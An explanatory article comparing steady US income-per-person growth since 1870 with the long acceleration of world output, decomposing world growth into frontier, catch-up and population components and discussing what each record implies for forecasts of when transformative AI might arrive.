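# Steady growth at the economic frontier, accelerating world growth, and what each implies about when transformative AI arrives

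## What are the two growth records, and why do they point to different futures?

Two long records of economic growth lead to different expectations for the rest of this century. In the United States, income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2% a year since about 1870. The growth rate of total world output, however, rose over thousands of years from a few hundredths of a percent a year to about 3%. If the American pattern continues, people in 2100 will be several times richer than today, and the economy will otherwise behave much as it does now. If the older world pattern resumes, growth could reach ten times its present pace within decades. Researchers who try to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy have used both records, and their dates depend a good deal on which one they extend.

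### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value, at current prices, of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians correct it for inflation so that a rise means more or better goods, not just higher prices. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. Dividing either total by population gives output per person, which economists also call income per person because the money buyers spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP therefore equals world population multiplied by average income, and it can double through a doubling of either one.

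The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate. The doubling time is exactly ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate written as a fraction. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer. At 2% a year income doubles every 35 years, and at 3% output doubles about every 23.

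Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. An income of $100 that grows by 2% a year reaches $200 after 35 years, $400 after 70 and $800 after 105. The yearly gain in dollars keeps getting larger, but every doubling takes the same time. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such growth is a straight line.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises over time. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows at 1% a year, and the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. The first doubling takes about 70 years, the next 35, the third 17.5, and the fourth just under 9. Output reaches 6,400 after about 138 years, compared with about 420 years at a steady 1%. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the infinitely many doublings that remain would all fit into about two more years, and output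 would reach infinity around year 140. No real economy can do that, so people who fit such curves to history treat the date as a sign that some large change is near, not as a literal forecast.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a toy example to show how an economy's growth might accelerate for ordinary reasons. The economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, as a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling the first three inputs triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output rises fourfold in one generation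 and ninefold in the next. This acceleration depends on technology growing along with output. If technology stood still or could improve only at a fixed rate, growth could not accelerate in this way.

### The frontier record and the world record

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares the two records. One follows the frontier economy, the country or group of countries with the highest technology and income per person, for which economists usually use the United States. On a logarithmic chart, US GDP per person since 1870 lies close to a straight line, and the Great Depression is the only real exception. Davidson reports that it rose about 14-fold between 1870 and 2016, or slightly over 1.8% a year, which is usually rounded to 2%. If it grows at 2% a year from now on, Americans will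 be a little over four times as rich in 2100 as they are in 2026. World output would grow somewhat faster than 2% a year, because population is still growing and poorer countries are still catching up.

The world growth record is the estimated series of GWP from about 10,000 BCE to the present. Roodman starts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence income. It ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. In Davidson's reading of the series, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The table adds the doubling time for each rate.

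| Growth of world output per year | Doubling time | When growth first passed this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | around 1400 |
| 3% | about 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | never so far |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years, and the next took about 500. Davidson remarks that a naive extrapolation puts the rise from 3% to 30% only a few decades later. Taken literally, that extrapolation has already failed. If the interval had shrunk again by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, about 40 years after it reached 3%, but world growth is still in single figures. Anyone who expects the acceleration to resume therefore has to treat the last several decades as a pause.

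The early part of the series is also educated guesswork. Its first two values are 5,000 years apart, so a growth rate "in 5000 BCE" is an average between widely spaced estimates. Scholars do have some evidence, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. They can also estimate total output mainly from population, because most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence. In the plain-language companion to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) concedes that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, but he regards it as clear that growth was far slower in the distant past than it is now.

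### Three differences at once

The two growth records measure different things, so a person can accept every number in both. If average income rises by 2% a year and population by 1%, total output rises by about 3%, which is roughly the pace of the world economy today. The records point to different futures only when someone extrapolates them, because they cover different places and periods and use different measures.

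It matters whether growth is measured at the frontier or across the whole world, because poor countries can grow very fast by adopting technology already in use at the frontier. Economists call this catch-up growth. Chinese GDP, for example, grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. A country at the frontier has nobody to copy and must wait for new technology. World growth can therefore speed up while the leading economy grows at its old pace. Davidson thinks that between 1900 and 1960, catch-up raised the growth of gross world product (GWP) while income per person at the frontier kept growing at about the same rate as before.

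The choice of measure matters because a larger population adds to GWP even when income per person stays the same. Roodman points out that through most of history, growth in world output was mostly population growth. New ideas about growing wheat or raising sheep eventually led to more farmers, but hardly to richer ones. Total output therefore rose over those millennia while income per person stayed nearly flat. Davidson uses GWP because it is the quantity he wants to forecast, which is a sensible reason. He also says that the GWP series provides the strongest argument for explosive growth, and a sceptic may fairly bear that in mind.

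The frontier record covers about 150 years of American growth, while the world record covers about 12,000 years. Davidson finds that long-run series of income per person in the United States, England and France also show accelerating growth. Growth at the frontier has been steady only since the late nineteenth century. The acceleration in world output is also limited to part of the record, since its growth rate has not continued to rise since about the 1960s.

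Switching from one record to the other changes all three things at once, so the two headline trends alone don't show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### Two reference classes for one forecast

There are broadly two ways to forecast an event. One is to study the details of the case, which for AI include the abilities of present systems, the cost of computing power and the amount of money behind research. The other, which forecasters call the outside view, is to ask only how similar cases turned out. To estimate how long a new railway will take to build, a forecaster can inspect the engineers' schedule or look up how long the last fifty railways took. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on which one is chosen, because the last fifty railways in one country may have little in common with the last fifty in another.

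In an earlier report, Davidson took an outside view of AI that did not use growth. He drew analogies between the development of human-level AI and past technological developments, and his central estimate was a chance of about 20% that human-level AI will arrive by 2100. His reference class was a set of technologies, whereas a forecaster who extends an economic trend uses a data series. The two main candidates for that series are the frontier record and the world record.

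In what Davidson calls the standard story, the steady growth of income per person at the frontier continues at a similar rate until 2100. He defines this story broadly enough to include a marked slowdown or a rise to 4% a year, but a jump to 30% would be a very large break with experience. His explosive growth story starts from the record of world growth and has the rate continuing to rise, so it would be surprising if no such jump came. The curve that Roodman fits to the world record reaches infinity in 2047. Part of the later argument is about why growth stopped accelerating and became steady. The leading candidate is the demographic transition, after which richer people had fewer children instead of more.

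### Why economic growth is used to date AI

Economic growth is relevant to when transformative AI might arrive because the term is defined by AI's effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on the timing, and Davidson quotes her as using the term for AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. Cotra put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

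Under Cotra's definition, if economic history gave strong reasons to expect world output to grow by about 3% a year until 2100, it would also give strong reasons to expect no transformative AI this century, however impressive the systems in laboratories became. Davidson wrote his report to find out whether history does give such reasons. He defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, which is the top of Cotra's range.

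Ten years of growth at 3% make the world economy about a third larger, while ten years at 30% make it nearly fourteen times larger, which is about the factor by which American income per person rose between 1870 and 2016. Davidson illustrates this speed with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. No large economy has come near 30% growth. Even China, which could adopt richer countries' technology, never sustained more than about 10%.

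Statisticians can check the growth-based definition, but it does not capture everything people mean by powerful AI. Software could upend science or warfare and still leave GWP growth well below 20%, for example if some essential jobs still needed people. Growth could also explode for other reasons. Davidson leaves a 2% chance of explosive growth even if nobody builds AI that can replace human workers, and mentions emulating human brains on computers and radical biotechnology as possible causes.

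A growth explosion can also come years after the technology that causes it. Davidson provisionally allows about two decades between AI that can do any job a person can do remotely and growth of 30%, because it takes time to build enough machines to add much to the human workforce. He expects the actual delay to be a matter of years.

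## How steady has growth been in the leading economy?

In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that output per person in industrial countries grows at a roughly constant rate, and economists have built much of their theory of growth on this regularity. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of what full automation would do to growth, call it a cornerstone of the subject but add that over a longer horizon it looks like a recent anomaly. A forecaster who extends the American trend to 2100 relies on Kaldor's regularity. It fits output per person in the United States since about 1870 very well, but it fits less well before 1870, in Britain and France, or for total output.

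### The American averages

Long-run comparisons of income usually start from the Maddison Project, which continues Angus Maddison's work. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023) covers 169 countries and ends in 2022. It was still the latest release in June 2026, according to freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026). For later years, the best figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes them in its FRED database.

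Researchers have averaged growth over several periods, using these series and their predecessors. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson also gives about 2% since 1900. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, measured shorter periods on either side of the Great Depression. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, a World Bank series, can be used to calculate growth in the 1960s, and FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* has the official figures up to the third quarter of 2026.

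| Period | Average yearly growth of US output per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 to the late 2010s | 1.7% | Roodman |
| 1870–2016 | slightly over 1.8% | Davidson |
| 1880–1929 | 1.81% | Jones |
| 1900 to about 2020 | about 2% | Davidson |
| 1929–1987 | 1.75% | Jones |
| 1950–1987 | 1.91% | Jones |
| 1960–1969 | 3.3% | calculated from FRED |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.8% | FRED |

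Most of the long averages differ because they start in different years. The average since 1820 is lower because it includes fifty slow years before 1870. Rounding and differences between editions of the data account for some of the rest. For example, Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which documents the Maddison series, explains that the compilers compare countries using 1990 prices up to 1990 and 2011 prices from 2011 onwards. The two sets of prices do not quite agree, so the compilers spread the mismatch evenly over the growth rates of the years between. A country's growth from 1990 to 2011 can therefore be a little higher or lower in the Maddison series than in its national accounts.

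The most useful single figure for growth is 1.8% a year since 1870. It covers the whole steady period and is close to Jones's averages for the years before and after 1929. At 1.8%, Americans in 2100 would be about 3.7 times as rich as in 2026, not much less than at the customary 2%, so choosing between the two rates hardly affects a forecast about explosive growth.

The row for the 1960s shows income per person growing nearly twice as fast as its long-run average for nine years, so growth is "constant" only when averaged over several decades. A chart that began in 1960 would show a long slowdown after those years, though much of it would be a return to the usual pace.

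### A forecast made in 1929

Charles Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person from 1880 to 1929, then extends it to 1987. The forecast overshoots by only about 5%. Growth of 1.81% a year multiplies income by about 2.8 over those 58 years, so a 5% error means misjudging the yearly rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Growth had not accelerated, despite electrification, two generations of rising education and the arrival of the computer. The forecast would have looked badly wrong in 1933, however, and it proved accurate only because the economy returned to its old path after the Depression and the war.

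Jones also ran four formal tests on yearly growth rates between 1880 and 1987.

1. He regressed growth on time, to see whether it drifted up or down. It rose by 0.013 percentage points per decade, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
2. He ran an augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which checks whether a shock to the growth rate lasts forever. The test firmly rejected that idea. About a quarter of a shock carried over into the following year, so hardly any of it was left after three.
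3. He searched the years from 1896 to 1970 for the likeliest date of a one-time change in average growth. The best candidate was 1933, after which growth was 1.6 points higher. The test statistic was 2.14, however, and it would have had to reach 6.17 to pass even a lenient test at the 15% level.
4. He left out the years of the Depression and the Second World War and compared average growth in 1880–1929 with that in 1950–1987. The two averages differed by less than a tenth of a point.

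These tests found no change, but they do not rule one out. Yearly growth rates vary so much that even averages over forty or fifty years are imprecise. Jones reports that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between his two periods runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The interval for the trend runs from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade. A trend at the upper end would have added about three percentage points to the growth rate over the whole period.

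The 1929 forecast is better evidence than the tests, because the effects of booms and slumps on the level of income largely cancel out over half a century. If growth had been 1.88 percentage points higher from 1950 onwards, and income in 1950 was close to its old trend, income in 1987 would have been about twice the forecast. It was 5% below the forecast, so an increase anywhere near that size is very unlikely. A change of two or three tenths of a point could still be consistent with the data.

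### More research and investment, the same growth

Jones ran his tests in order to judge two families of growth models that were popular at the time. In the first, known as AK models, output is proportional to a broad stock of capital that includes skills. A country that permanently invests a larger share of its output then grows permanently faster. In the second family, growth comes from research, and the key equation is

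growth rate of technology = δ × number of researchers,

where δ is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for as long as the extra researchers stay at work.

Both kinds of input rose a great deal after 1950. Investment in machinery, vehicles and other durable equipment rose from just over 4% of GDP to more than 7% in the United States, and by a similar amount in France, Germany and Britain. American adults aged 25 and over had an average of 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in the late 1980s. Population growth explains only part of that increase, because the share of American workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993 (Jones 2002).

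According to the research equation, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. It had no clear trend in the United States and Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Because ideas cross borders, Jones considered whether the country was the wrong unit and pooled the four countries. Pooling does not remove the discrepancy, since the number of researchers rose steeply in each of them.

The AK models did only slightly better. Jones estimated how growth responds when a country permanently raises its investment share by one percentage point. Growth rises at first, but the effect disappears within eight to ten years, leaving output per person only about 1% higher than it would have been. Jones concluded that either an equal drag offset every change that should have raised growth, which he regarded as an astonishing coincidence, or such changes do not alter the long-run growth rate.

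Growth theorists have since offered explanations for the constant rate, but forecasters don't need to choose among them. Large and lasting increases in research and investment did not change the American growth rate, so a further increase of the same kind is weak evidence that the rate is about to change. Steady growth may not continue, however, because the United States needed about five times as many researchers to maintain it and may not be able to repeat that increase indefinitely.

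### Breaks around the Depression and the wars

Growth has been much less regular in other rich countries. Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, tested output in 16 countries for structural change, meaning a lasting shift in the trend. Their tests look for both the existence of a break and its date, because choosing a date in advance, such as 1929 or 1945, risks finding a break because the date already looked important. Most of the countries grew fairly steadily for a long stretch before the Depression and the wars interrupted the trend.

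Chen and Zivot later re-examined these breaks with a different statistical method that allowed for several per country. Most of the countries they studied grew faster after the war than before their first break. They also found little evidence of slowdowns after the war, and regard their results as consistent with models in which growth increases over the long run. These results challenge Kaldor's regularity, although many of the countries were well behind the leader.

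Jones found a similar pattern in 14 advanced economies besides the United States. The table gives his estimates for six of them. The first column of figures shows the difference between average growth in 1900–1929 and in 1950–1987, and the second shows the change in the growth rate per decade after 1950.

| Country | Rise in average growth, in percentage points | Change in growth per decade, 1950–88, in percentage points |
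|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Britain | 1.6 | about 0 |
| France | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Germany | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Italy | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Japan | 4.0 | −1.8 |

The British rise is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the French and Canadian rises are not significant. The pattern still differs from the American one. Japan's growth jumped after the war and then declined slowly, and growth in the other defeated countries did the same to a lesser degree.

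Jones attributes the jump to postwar reconstruction. The war had destroyed factories and equipment, so each new machine added a great deal to output, and Marshall Plan aid helped pay for the machines. Growth then fell back as the countries caught up. Of the six countries with a statistically significant jump, all but Australia had suffered badly in the war. If Jones is right, these countries were catching up with a frontier that continued to move at its old pace, so their acceleration is weak evidence about growth at the frontier. Britain fits this account least well, because its growth was higher after 1950 and did not decline again before 1988.

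### Before 1870 and since the mid-2000s

American growth was also slower before 1870. Roodman's average of 1.7% a year since 1820 implies that income per person rose nearly 29-fold by 2019, while Davidson's figures imply that it rose nearly 15-fold between 1870 and 2019. Income therefore roughly doubled between 1820 and 1870, growing about 1.3% a year. Both published averages are rounded, so the true rate in their data could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 1.6%. Growth in that half-century was probably at least a third of a percentage point below the later average.

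Data for this period are poor. Our World in Data warns that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP anywhere before 1900. For earlier centuries, historians mostly estimate income indirectly, from real wages and the share of people living in towns. The evidence has grown from 158 observations before 1820 in the original Maddison dataset to nearly 2,800 in the 2023 edition, but most of it is still indirect. The exact American growth rate before 1870 is therefore too uncertain to support strong conclusions, though it would take a large error to remove the slow start altogether.

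Davidson, writing in 2021, saw no sign that frontier growth was speeding up and thought that recent data suggested a slowdown, if anything. Economists often date the slowdown to the mid-2000s. Average growth since then depends heavily on how one treats two unusual shocks, the deep recession of 2008–09 and the pandemic.

The latest official figures are close to the old average. In the five quarters from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, US output per person was 2.1%, 1.6%, 2.3%, 1.9% and 1.8% above its level a year earlier. The first and last of these figures imply that output per person grew by a little over 1.9% a year in the two years to the third quarter of 2026. The slowdown did not continue in those years and growth showed no sign of accelerating, but two years are too few to show that the slowdown is over.

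Tests like the ones Jones used could not rule out a change of 1.5 percentage points between two periods of about fifty and forty years, so they would be very unlikely to detect a fall of half a point over twenty. A lasting fall of that size would still matter a good deal to living standards. With growth of 1.3% a year rather than 1.8%, Americans in 2100 would be about 2.6 times as rich as in 2026, instead of 3.7 times. The fall would matter much less to the argument about AI, because both rates are far below 30%.

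### Which country is the leader?

All the figures so far treat the United States as the frontier economy, but it has not always been the richest country, and the date it took the lead is uncertain. Maddison originally estimated that it overtook Britain in the early years of the twentieth century, while other scholars have argued that it was already ahead in the 1870s. The current database uses a comparison of prices and incomes for 1907–1909, in which American output per person was 26% above Britain's. Working backwards from that comparison puts the two countries level in 1880.

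To go from level with Britain in 1880 to 26% ahead in about 1908, the United States had to grow roughly 0.8 percentage points a year faster. If American growth was near its usual 1.8%, British growth was near 1%. Growth at the frontier over those decades would therefore be near 1.8% if the change of leader is dated to 1880 and near 1% if it is dated to 1908, even with the same figures for both countries.

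Estimates of British growth after that date also rest partly on the compilers' judgment. They had to adjust one country's series to make the two records agree with the 1907–1909 comparison. They chose to adjust the British series for 1908–1950 because they doubted its price data, given the inflation of the two world wars. They say future research will have to assess this choice.

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, combined data from successive productivity leaders (the Netherlands, Britain and the United States) into one series and found that growth had accelerated since 1700. His series starts 170 years before the steady American record. Someone who extended it would expect the frontier's growth rate to keep rising, rather than stay constant as the American record would suggest.

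A weakness of Romer's method is that it picks each period's leader with hindsight. If one country starts with an income of 100 and grows by 1% a year, while another starts at 50 and grows by 2% a year, the second overtakes the first after about 70 years. A series that always follows the richer country grows by 1% a year until then and by 2% a year afterwards, so its growth accelerates even though neither country's growth rate has changed.

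The same thing happens with any number of countries that grow at constant rates. Each is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only get steeper. A series of leaders will therefore show acceleration even if no country ever accelerates. A forecaster in 1700 could not have drawn the series, because nobody could have known which countries would take the lead.

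A similar problem arose in an older dispute about growth. Several economists had found that poorer countries tend to catch up with richer ones, but their samples consisted mostly of countries that had ended up rich. According to Romer, Bradford De Long showed in 1988 that this selection apparently accounted for most of the evidence of catch-up. In a broad sample for 1960–1985, poor countries grew no faster than rich ones on average.

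The objection weakens Romer's series, but growth also accelerated within individual countries. Romer himself discussed rising growth in income per person in several developed countries, and American growth was slower before 1870 than after. For some purposes, such as forecasting how fast the best available technology improves, it is also right to follow the richest economy at each date, whichever country that is.

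Hindsight also affects the usual choice of the United States as the frontier economy. Economists use it because it took the lead in the late nineteenth century and kept it. If its growth rate had halved in 1920, it would probably have lost the lead, and economists would now use another country. Part of the steadiness of the American record may therefore come from how they chose the country. Roodman avoids switching between leaders by using France throughout as a proxy for frontier productivity, and his French series starts long before 1870.

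### Total output has slowed

The straight line describes output per person. Growth in total American output has slowed because population growth has slowed. Roodman reports that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person had grown by the same 1.7% a year in both decades, growth in total output would have dropped from about 4.7% to 2.4%, and the doubling time would have risen from 15 years to 29. Income per person grew more slowly before 1870, which puts the starting figure nearer 4.2%, but the decline is still large.

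Later data show the same decline. Total US output grew by about 3.7% a year between 1950 and 1959, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for United States*, which draws on the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. Official figures in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* show growth of 6.2% in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. Growth was then 2.5%, 2.9%, 2.8% and 2.1% in the years from 2022 to 2025, an average of about 2.6%.

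According to Our World in Data, the early American economy also grew in two ways until about 1870, by taking in newly settled territory and by developing the cities and industry of the east coast. Estimates of eighteenth-century incomes cover the settler colonies but not the indigenous population. Some of the growth in total output therefore came from expanding the boundary of the economy that statisticians measured, which a mature economy cannot repeat.

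This decline matters because forecasts of explosive growth are about total output, or gross world product. If population growth and catch-up growth both fade, world growth will fall towards the frontier rate of about 2%, even if that rate never changes.

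## Why did world output accelerate, and why has it stopped accelerating?

World output grew by about 1% a year between 1820 and 1870 and by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and has grown by a little over 3% a year since. American income per person grew by less than 2.5% a year in each of these periods, so the usual explanation for the acceleration is that population grew faster and poorer countries began to catch up. Checked period by period against Angus Maddison's estimates, this explanation accounts for about 70% of the rise, although the share depends on how one treats the years of depression and war.

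### Splitting world growth into three parts

GWP is population multiplied by average income, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Average world income can in turn grow at the pace of the frontier, or faster, or slower. That gives

GWP growth = frontier growth + (world income growth − frontier growth) + population growth,

where frontier growth and world income growth both refer to income per person. The expression in brackets is the catch-up term. It is positive when the average person's income grows faster than the average American's, and negative when it grows more slowly. Between 1950 and 1973, for example, GWP grew by 4.8% a year and population by 1.9%, so average income grew by 2.9%. American income per person grew by 2.4%, which leaves 0.5 percentage points for catch-up.

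The formula is an accounting identity. It adds frontier growth and then subtracts it, so it holds for any frontier growth figure and cannot identify causes. For example, if a vaccine from a rich country saves children in a poor one, the formula counts the extra people as population growth, even though frontier technology caused it.

The catch-up term also changes when the shares of world population living in rich and poor countries change. Suppose half of humanity lives in a country with an income of $10,000 per person and the other half in a country with $1,000, and neither income changes. The world average is $5,500. If the poor country's population triples, the average falls to $3,250 and the catch-up term turns negative, although neither country has become poorer per person.

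Maddison's world totals end in 2008 and are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. In a chapter for the OECD, Jutta Bolt tested several ways of projecting GDP backwards and concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark still gives the most plausible results. The rates in the table come from Maddison's totals and are continuously compounded, so each is the change in the natural logarithm divided by the number of years. These rates add up exactly but are slightly lower than ordinary yearly percentages (4.8% in the table corresponds to 4.9%).

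| Period | GWP growth, % a year | Frontier (US) income per person | Catch-up | Population | US income as a multiple of the world average, end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1950–73 | 4.8 | 2.4 | +0.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1973–2008 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

### Where the acceleration came from

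Before 1820 nearly all growth in output was growth in population. In Maddison's estimates, world output grew by about 0.01% a year in the first millennium, 0.14% between 1000 and 1500, and 0.3% between 1500 and 1820. Income per person grew by only about 0.05% a year from 1000 to 1820. Output growth slowed from 0.3% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.1% in the seventeenth, then rose to 0.5% in 1700–1820.

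According to *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. That date fits income per person but not total output. It would fit income per person even better with the revised figures of Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima, who estimate that average income in Western Europe was the same in 1820 as in 1500.

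From 1820 to 1950 the catch-up term was negative because the leader pulled away from everyone else. In 1820 more than half of the world's people lived in China and India. By 1870 American income per person had nearly doubled, while Indian income had not changed and Chinese income had fallen by about a tenth. Chinese income per person was still lower in 1950 than in 1820. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950.

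World growth nevertheless rose by 1.2 percentage points between 1820–70 and 1870–1913. Faster American growth contributed 0.5 points and faster population growth 0.4. The remaining 0.3 came from the catch-up term, because the rest of the world was falling behind more slowly than before. Growth then fell by 0.3 points in 1913–50, as declines in American growth and the catch-up term outweighed a small rise in population growth.

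The big jump came after 1950, when world growth rose by 3 percentage points. Catch-up with the United States contributed 1.2 points, population 1.0 and American growth 0.8. This catch-up was mainly in countries that were already fairly rich or had been devastated by the war. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew to six times its 1950 level in Japan and two and a half times in Western Europe. India and Africa fell further behind the United States over the same years.

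World growth rose by 3.8 percentage points between 1820–70 and 1950–73. Population accounts for 1.5 of them, catch-up for 1.2 and the frontier for 1.1. Population and catch-up therefore explain most of the acceleration, as the usual account holds, but more than a quarter of it came from faster growth in the leading economy.

The frontier's share falls from a quarter to 13% if the years of depression and war are not treated as a separate period, because American growth of 2.4% after 1950 was partly a recovery from the slow decades before it. From 1913 to 1973, American income per person grew by 1.9% a year, almost the same as in 1870–1913, while GWP growth rose from 2.1% to 2.9%. Population supplied about 60% of that smaller rise and catch-up about 27%. This agrees with Davidson's view that frontier growth changed little between 1900 and 1960 while world growth rose. On these averages, however,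 world growth stayed near 2% until 1950, so lasting growth above 3% began later than Davidson's date of "shortly after 1900".

The figures also depend on which country counts as the leader. Maddison originally put Britain ahead until the early twentieth century. British income per person grew by only 1.0% a year in 1870–1913, against 1.3% for the world average. With Britain as leader, the catch-up term for those years is +0.3 instead of −0.5, partly because the United States then counts as a country catching up. For 1820–70 the term is clearly negative with either leader. The claim that catch-up did not begin until after 1950 therefore holds only if the United States is treated as the leader throughout.

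### Growing populations in poor countries

The zero for catch-up in 1973–2008 looks odd, since China was booming in those years. Part of the explanation is that the world's population was shifting towards poorer regions. The share living in Western Europe, Japan, North America, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18% in 1973 to 13% in 2008, while Africa's share rose from 10% to nearly 15%.

We can estimate the size of this effect by dividing the world into eight large regions and giving each its 2008 income per person but its 1973 share of population. World income per person in 2008 would then have been about $8,800 instead of $7,600. It would have grown by 2.2% a year from 1973 instead of 1.8%, and the catch-up term would have been about +0.4. The same calculation for 1950–73 raises the catch-up term from 0.5 to 0.9.

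These adjusted figures are a better guide to whether poorer regions were gaining on the United States, but the unadjusted figures are right for forecasting GWP, because world output depends on where people actually live. The shift will also continue. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025), a survey of economists' forecasts, uses United Nations (UN) projections in which Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's people rises from under 15% in 2020 to 22.5% in 2050. Unless African incomes grow much faster than they have so far, its growing share will hold down the world average.

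### The slowdown since the 1960s

Gross world product (GWP) grew faster in 1950–73 than in any later period. It grew by 3.2% a year in 1973–89 and by 3.4% in 1989–2008. In Roodman's series, GWP reaches about $74 trillion in 2019, which implies growth of about 3.4% a year after 2008 as well. Growth therefore fell by about a third after 1973 and has stayed near that lower rate. Output took 14 to 15 years to double at the 1950–73 rate and has taken about 21 years since. Growth at the economic frontier has been roughly steady for 150 years, so neither frontier growth nor world growth has accelerated for about fifty years.

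World growth was 1.5 percentage points lower in 1973–2008 than in 1950–73. Slower growth at the frontier accounts for 0.6 points of the fall, weaker catch-up for 0.5 and slower population growth for 0.4. Much of the frontier slowdown was a return to normal after unusually good decades.

The catch-up term rose from −0.6 in 1973–89 to +0.5 in 1989–2008. It was negative in the first period because incomes grew by about 1% a year or less in Latin America, Africa and the Soviet Union, while American income grew by 2.0%. In the second period, income per person grew by almost 7% a year in China and about 4.5% in India, while American growth slowed to 1.6%. The stronger catch-up was enough to offset both the slower American growth and a fall in population growth from 1.7% to 1.3% a year.

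Recent estimates of world growth depend heavily on China, whose official growth rates many economists doubt. Our World in Data explains that the Maddison Project now uses Harry Wu's reconstruction of Chinese output, which generally shows slower growth than the official statistics. China's share of GWP averaged about an eighth between 1989 and 2008, so an error of one percentage point in its growth rate would change world growth by little more than a tenth of a point. Correcting errors in the Chinese data therefore wouldn't raise recent world growth to its 1960s rate.

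### The year the singularity was cancelled

The best-known account of this slowdown is *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who credits most of its ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A singularity here is the date at which a fitted super-exponential curve reaches infinity.

He starts from a model that Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, published with two colleagues in 1960. Land can feed only so many people, and population grows until it reaches that limit. Better technology raises the limit. Each person has some small chance of making a useful discovery, so a larger population raises the limit faster, and as the population grows, it raises the limit faster still.

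Growth of this kind is super-exponential. The curve von Foerster fitted to actual population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Alexander, the exact date was mostly a joke, but the curve matched history closely until about 1960.

Alexander then plots the time world output took to double against the years remaining until 2020, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line that implies infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. He argues that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England with the same data would have predicted roughly the same date. After about 1960, the doubling times stop shrinking.

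Alexander attributes both the acceleration and its end to population. For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. In the twentieth century people began to have fewer children than they could feed, for reasons that economists still debate. Extra output went into machines and higher incomes instead, and in his words "tractors can't invent things". The growth rate then levelled off because the number of potential inventors was no longer growing ever faster.

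Christiano therefore also holds the unusual view that the Industrial Revolution did not change the trend in total output. He argues that technology had begun to improve faster than people could reproduce, so the gains started to raise incomes as well as population. Maddison's figures fit part of this. Population growth accounted for about 85% of GWP growth between 1500 and 1820, but less than 40% between 1870 and 1913.

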